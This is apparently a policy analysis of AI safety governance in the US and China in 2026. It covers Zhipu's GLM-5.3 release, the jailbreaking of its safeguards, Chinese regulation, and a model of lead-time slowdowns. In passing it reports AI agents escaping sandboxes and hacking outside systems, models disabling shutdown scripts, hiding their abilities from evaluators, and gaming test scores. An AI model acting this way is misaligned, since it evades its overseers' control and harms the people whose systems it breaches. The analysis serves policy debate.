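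Zhipu planned to release the model in three stages. Selected security partners would test it in controlled settings, then more customers would get access through Zhipu's servers, and finally the company would publish the complete weights. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

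GLM-5.3's model card reports three hacking benchmarks. On one of them, ExploitBench, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. These tests measure how dangerous the model could be, so publishing the results was useful to defenders. But the card has no results on how often GLM-5.3 refuses malicious requests or whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Zhipu doesn't seem to have published what its partners found either.

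The delay lasted two weeks, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* confirms. That is little time to repair software, since security researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. American restrictions had given defenders more time. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking, and Anthropic had used that time to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

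Zhipu described several safeguards for GLM-5.3, but most of them work only on its own servers:

- A program screens each request before the model answers. Someone who runs the weights on other machines can simply leave it out.
- Zhipu monitors the model's reasoning as it works. It can't see what happens on other people's computers.
- Only verified users were to get the most sensitive hacking functions. This is hard to reconcile with publishing the complete weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to unlock those functions.
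- Zhipu trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. This safeguard is part of the weights, but users can train it away.

GLM-5.3's refusal training was weak even before anyone removed it. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu, but the security firm Irregular found much the same, with GLM-5.3 refusing none of the offensive tasks in its simulated attacks. CAISI (2026) had already found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

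Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights, but argued that openness helps those who protect software. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company listed 2,436 vulnerabilities its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models declined to help.

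But attackers can use the same ability, and they need only one unrepaired flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, while Zhipu lifted its restrictions after two weeks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out. Lambert argues in Interconnects that one company's caution matters little because another will soon publish a similar model. He wants governments or industry coalitions to organise the repair of vulnerable software. If he is right, Zhipu handled the release better than its Chinese competitors had, but the delay did little to reduce the risk.

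### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. If a public service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This requirement covers practically every general-purpose chatbot. The Measures also restrict illegal content and protect personal data. China has separate rules for human-like AI companions.

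Chinese regulators mainly check that a model's answers comply with state content rules and avoid politically sensitive topics. According to the Asia Society, regulators pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or to systems that escape human control. No binding rule seems to require developers to test before release whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a model still in training, which is the stage at which DeepSeek's agents misbehaved. Enforcement is also uneven. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2025), cited in *Local detours on a narrow path*, describes enforcement as campaigns that follow state or party orders, rather than steady supervision.

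China's system would make it easier to add tests for dangerous behaviour. The CAC already deals with all the major developers before they launch a chatbot, so it could add the tests to an existing procedure if Beijing wanted them. An American regulator would first need new powers.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The agencies called on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should keep final authority over an agent's decisions. Agents in sensitive industries could face extra tests and product recalls.

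China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first such standard, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Until it takes effect, the most detailed Chinese documents on loss of control are voluntary.

### Official frameworks for extreme risks

China's official AI safety framework has covered loss of control since its first edition in September 2024. That edition did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

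By the third edition, in September 2026, some of these risks had already occurred. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to control where this leads. It acknowledges that users may remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers can't update every copy.

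In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for testing for AI risks. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and sets two kinds of threshold. "Yellow lines" are early warnings, and "red lines" are levels of risk that a developer should never cross. The framework resembles those of American developers, but the laboratory can't make Alibaba or Moonshot follow it.

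The government also supports testing bodies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in February 2025 China launched a network of institutions, which China presents as its counterpart to bodies such as UK AISI.

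It is less clear how much priority these risks get. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape control but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *AI Safety in China* reports that Concordia AI's monitoring in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

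### Escapes and disclosure

The most serious known accidents of 2026 happened at American companies, despite their better safety grades. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the internet.

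This doesn't show that Chinese developers are more careful. Their models are less capable, and Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they ran into such cases. Kimi K3 came closer than most when it bypassed a UK AISI test sandbox in August.

Incidents in China may also remain secret. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether something like the Hugging Face attack has happened there. Chinese companies face less public scrutiny than American ones, and their employees have not spoken out in the same way.

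Warnings from the United States, by contrast, reached China quickly. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems, and two weeks later TC260 described such a case in its framework. Chinese regulators belonged to no Western arrangement, but they learned of the danger within about two months of the July attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made the attack public. DeepSeek's September disclosure is a rare example of a similar warning from a Chinese developer.

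## Whether rules for a few Western developers could leave China out

Chinese regulators learned from the July attack on Hugging Face without signing an agreement. If corrections always spread that easily, Western governments could regulate only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and let everyone else learn from them, without needing an agreement with China that would be slow to negotiate and hard to verify. Whether this could work depends mainly on how long a correction takes compared with how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones.

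### The argument in four premises

In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps. By the fourth, AI systems are seeking power in ways nobody intended and have done more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. In the fifth, this continues until people permanently lose control. He gave that step a 40% chance if the first four happen, so he thought people would probably still stop the process even after that much damage. But they can stop it only if the correction reaches every developer that can build such systems.

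The case for leaving China out therefore needs four premises:

1. Danger appears first at the American leaders.
2. The leaders can correct it in less time than the lag.
3. Followers don't catch up while the leaders slow down to make the correction.
4. Followers then adopt the correction, or something else holds them back.

All four have to be true for the argument to hold. If they were independent and each were 80% likely, the chance of that would be 41%.

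### Where danger appears first

The first premise is plausible for accidents that require a very capable model, because the developer with the most capable systems will usually run into them first. The worst known accidents of 2026 did happen at American companies.

Other accidents can happen through carelessness alone, even at a developer behind the frontier. DeepSeek was months behind when its agents tried to forge user requests during training. A developer that is behind can also train its models in a way the leaders never tried, in which case the leaders can't warn it about the risks.

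A Chinese developer may also have a better model than outsiders know of. Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook, told Axios in June that Americans would be arrogant to assume they had the best systems. He offered no evidence, and a secret lead is unlikely when China's public models are several months behind.

The premise is weakest for deliberate misuse. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview months before Zhipu had GLM-5.3, but gave it only to selected defenders. The risk that any criminal could use such a model began when Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. Much of the danger in this case therefore appeared first in China, although a U.S. developer had the capability earlier.

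### How long a correction takes

To correct a fault, a developer has to notice it, find the cause, develop a fix and check that it works. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that this takes months. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, OpenAI's agents also turned up in a German software wiki and two Australian government systems after the July attack. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. In late September, more than two months after the attack, it paused training and cancelled a release, so it evidently didn't consider the problem solved. A follower as quick as Moonshot could have caught up in that time, but not one seven months behind.

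The best reply is that a warning can reach Chinese developers before a fix does. A Chinese developer could then keep its own agents off the open internet without waiting for OpenAI's solution. The leading developers may also notice a fault while a model is still internal, which would give them an extra month or more.

That works for faults with a simple precaution, but some faults may have none. Carlsmith points out that noticing a problem is different from solving it. A developer might train away the behaviour it can see and leave the cause in place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI safety research needs an extra year or two. If he is right, the second premise is false for the most serious faults, because almost all estimates of the lag in 2026 are shorter than a year. The leaders would then have to slow down to gain the time.

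### How much delay a lead can buy

A simple model shows how much time a slowdown could gain before the followers catch up. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose the followers are $L$ months behind and that both sides would normally advance equally fast, by one month of progress per month. The leaders then cut their pace by a share $s$. The followers' pace falls by $d\times s$, because part of their progress comes from copying the leaders' methods, distilling their models and building on their discoveries. If $d=0$, the followers are fully independent. If $d=1$, they slow down exactly as much as the leaders. Each month the gap shrinks by

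$$(1-ds)-(1-s)=s(1-d)$$

so the followers reach parity after

$$T=\frac{L}{s(1-d)}$$

months. By then the leaders have lost $s$ months of progress per month, which makes a total delay of

$$sT=\frac{L}{1-d}$$

The delay does not depend on the share $s$. With a lag of seven months and independent followers, leaders who stop completely lose their lead after seven months, so the delay is seven months. If they halve their pace instead, their lead lasts 14 months, but they make seven months of progress in that time, so the delay is again seven months.

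| Lag in months | Delay if $d=0$ | Delay if $d=0.5$ | $d$ needed for one year | $d$ needed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 8 months | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 7 months | 14 months | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10 months | 20 months | 0.17 | 0.58 |

With a seven-month lag, Amodei's year or two would require the followers to slow down about 42% to 71% as much as the leaders do.

How much the leaders slow down still matters if a dangerous level of capability is close. Suppose they would reach it in six months at full speed. Cutting their pace by a quarter would delay that by only two months, while halving it would delay it by six.

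**Chip shortages** would help the leaders. Suppose a shortage cuts the followers' pace by a fifth. With a seven-month lag, $d=0$ and leaders at half speed, the gap shrinks by 0.3 months per month instead of 0.5. The followers catch up after about 23 months, and the delay rises from seven months to almost twelve. Gentle slowdowns also become much more attractive, because the leaders could cut their pace by a fifth indefinitely without losing any of their lead.

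**AI-accelerated research** could help either side. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both used equally capable AI. The American developer could then slow its research by 47% and still match the Chinese developer's pace. But a slowdown might restrict this kind of research in the United States while Chinese developers remained free to do it. If the Chinese developers became 50% faster while the American developers halved their pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in seven months, and the slowdown would have delayed American progress by only three and a half months.

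Nobody has measured $d$, but Parrack's figure allows a very rough guess, since Parrack presents it only as a plausible value. If American developers did research 1.9 times as fast and Chinese developers learned nothing from them, the lag would grow by more than five months a year. It has not grown that fast, so either the 1.9 is too high or Chinese developers get nearly half of their progress from the leaders. If the second explanation is right, $d$ is about 0.47 and a seven-month lead would last about 13 months. A four-month lead, which is closer to most of the general estimates since the summer of 2026, would last less than eight.

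All of this assumes the lead is secure. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it, since one theft could reduce $L$ to almost nothing overnight. Parrack cites a 2024 study by the think tank RAND for the view that American developers were not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. A slowdown would give them time to improve their security, but they would have to do it before a theft erases the lead that the slowdown depends on.

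### Amodei's extra year or two

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed such a slowdown in September. Amodei thinks that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

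He doesn't want developers to stop training. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Amodei expects legal obstacles and says that some of this will need government support.
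3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In the model's terms, he assumes that $d$ is zero. He wants to keep the lead as large as possible, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his means as restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against theft and distillation.

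In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company has a commercial interest in a plan that slows the whole industry and keeps chips from its Chinese competitors, since this would help protect its position, but the plan would also require it to hold back its own models. According to Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support.

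### Is any lead large enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Qian sees this as a psychological problem more than a technical one. People who are anxious about losing to China notice every sign of Chinese strength, so no measured lead reassures them, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

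The model can make this objection more precise. Suppose the United States insists on always keeping a reserve of $R$ months. The delay is then

$$\frac{L-R}{1-d}$$

With a lag of seven months, a reserve of four months and a $d$ of 0.47, the slowdown gains less than six months. If policymakers want to keep the whole lead, $R$ equals $L$ and the delay is zero, however large the lead is. In that case, stricter export controls would increase the lead but would not make a slowdown acceptable.

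Public statements mostly support Qian. David Sacks, who according to Axios put the American lead at six to nine months in June, still opposed slowing American companies down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown in September with "whoever wins AI wins". But politicians can change their minds after an accident, and the Trump administration restricted Claude Fable 5 in June despite its fear of China. Qian has shown that nobody has yet named a sufficient lead, but someone still might.

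Parrack thinks the United States could use up its whole lead in model quality and still have an advantage over China, because it has about nine times as much AI compute. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many of them in its economy and armed forces. A steady pace might also cause little delay, because accidents and forced pauses have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

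This is a good answer to people who mainly fear military defeat, but it is less convincing about accidents, because running nine times as many copies of a faulty model also makes the fault more dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a related objection to Amodei, asking why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries.

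### What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5

The American restrictions that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 are the closest thing to a real test, though they lasted only 18 days. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 the day after the restrictions began, its founder, Tang Jie, contrasted his company's "radical openness" with American models that were "subject to revocation at any moment", according to Hindustan Times.

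Some experts told Geo News that the restrictions, along with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6, had increased demand for GLM-5.2. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that developers had become more aware of the risk of relying entirely on closed American models.

The restrictions can't have made GLM-5.2 better, because Zhipu must have finished training it before they began. The restrictions changed which model people used, but they may not explain most of that change. GLM-5.2 was also good at programming and cost less than a tenth as much per token as Fable 5. A RAND study cited by Geo News found that the global market share of Chinese language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1, when no American model had been switched off.

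The shift was also limited. Large companies typically need several months to change their AI systems, far longer than the restrictions lasted, and many banks and security firms won't use Chinese models at all. The analyst Poe Zhao expected customers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 while keeping OpenAI and Anthropic for the rest.

So June 2026 is weak evidence about the third premise, because the government restricted the use of one model while Anthropic could go on developing the next. Parrack instead proposes capping the compute that developers use for research while customers keep full access, which would give customers less reason to switch. But the June case does show that when access is restricted, some users will move to models with weaker safeguards, and their money will go to developers outside the rules.

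### Would followers adopt the fix?

Chinese developers will probably adopt a correction more readily if it improves their product than if it weakens the model or delays its release. An agent that invents results or ignores instructions is a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Zhipu's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 suggests that some Chinese developers will voluntarily accept a small disadvantage, but it is weak evidence about whether they would wait a year.

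Beijing could order Chinese developers to follow such rules, and President Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control. But the government would first have to believe the warning about AI's dangers, and it might suspect a trick if that warning came from the United States, which restricts chip exports to China.

The other possibility is to hold followers back, and in the model, better protection against copying does this surprisingly well. Suppose Chinese developers get 47% of their progress from the leaders and better protection halves that share. If the leaders then cut their pace by half, a seven-month lead allows about 24 months of delay instead of 13. Because the followers depend less on the leaders, the slowdown itself affects them less, but the loss of copied progress outweighs this.

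However, holding followers back makes them less likely to cooperate. Alberto quotes a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but Amodei does explicitly want to limit China's access to chips. A chip shortage also only delays a dangerous model, which Chinese developers will still build later unless they adopt the correction in the meantime.

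### Whom the existing rules and proposals bind

No arrangement yet covers all the developers near the frontier, and those with the widest reach demand the least or don't exist yet:

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What it requires | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls and outside auditors, with no legal force | Not covered |
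| EU AI Act | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU | Documentation, plus testing and incident reports for the largest models | Covered if they offer the model in the EU |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | Nothing; it is a public appeal | Not bound |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Exchanges of views and warnings about incidents | Not bound directly |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | The United States, China and other members | A limit on the size of training runs | Covered if China joins |

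The White House Accord comes closest to deliberately leaving China out. Six companies signed it on 29 September, and according to the Associated Press it calls for each of them to have a board committee. The government can't enforce the accord.

The EU AI Act is the only binding law in the table that covers Chinese developers. It applies wherever the developer is based, and publishing weights for download in Europe can count as offering a model there. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V4 Pro used just under that amount in pre-training, but post-training also counts and could push it over. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, one of the best hacking models in the world, may fall outside the strictest duties because its base model probably took about a third less computation than V4 Pro's. The European Commission can decide to apply those duties to such a model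 anyway. But a Chinese company could respond by not offering the model in Europe, and Europeans could probably still get copies from elsewhere.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, checks what they are used for and bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. V4 Pro's training run would be almost ten times the limit, and those of every leading American model would also far exceed it. The treaty would therefore stop the race for larger models in both countries and make the lag almost irrelevant. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for it.

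### What the US–China talks have produced

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warnings about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". Only the American version calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that name.

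Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations on 10 November by saying the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could have helped with the fourth premise, because Chinese developers publish very little about these tests.

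Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also doesn't cover the training of commercial models, where the accidents of 2026 began.

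The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. There seems to be no public report that officials held their dialogue in November. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

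The warning channel would be more useful for correction than the military agreement, but it needs preparation in both countries. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a government can pass on only what its companies choose to disclose. The two sides would also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to trigger a warning. Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not cover a dangerous training method that a developer discovers before any harm is done.

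Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, doubts that the current relationship allows much more than the September agreement. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Curing a defect and limiting capability

How much leaving China out matters depends on what a rule is for. Some rules fix a problem with one company's models or procedures. If OpenAI isolates its agents properly, they stop attacking outsiders, whatever Chinese developers do. Amodei's embedded evaluators are in this group, as are most audits, security requirements and incident reports.

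Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three American leaders has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and each of nine Chinese developers has a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 22%. A rule that lowers each American company's risk to 1% would reduce the total to about 11% without binding anyone in China. The benefit would be smaller if the Chinese developers became as capable as today's leaders and ran the same 5% risk.

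Other rules are meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability. In November the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If such a ban applied only to American companies, it would work until a developer elsewhere reached the forbidden level. With a seven-month lag and the rough guess for $d$, the ban would delay the first system at that level by about 13 months. The delay could be much shorter if someone stole an American model or Chinese developers used AI to speed up their research.

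Some rules address a safety problem but also put the companies that follow them at a disadvantage. Banning a training method that produces deceptive models removes that source of deception at the companies that comply. But if the method also makes models more capable, developers outside the rule have a reason to keep using it, and the companies that comply fall behind. Such rules are the hardest to confine to Western developers. They would need either a safe replacement that works as well as the banned method or China's participation before Western developers lose their lead.
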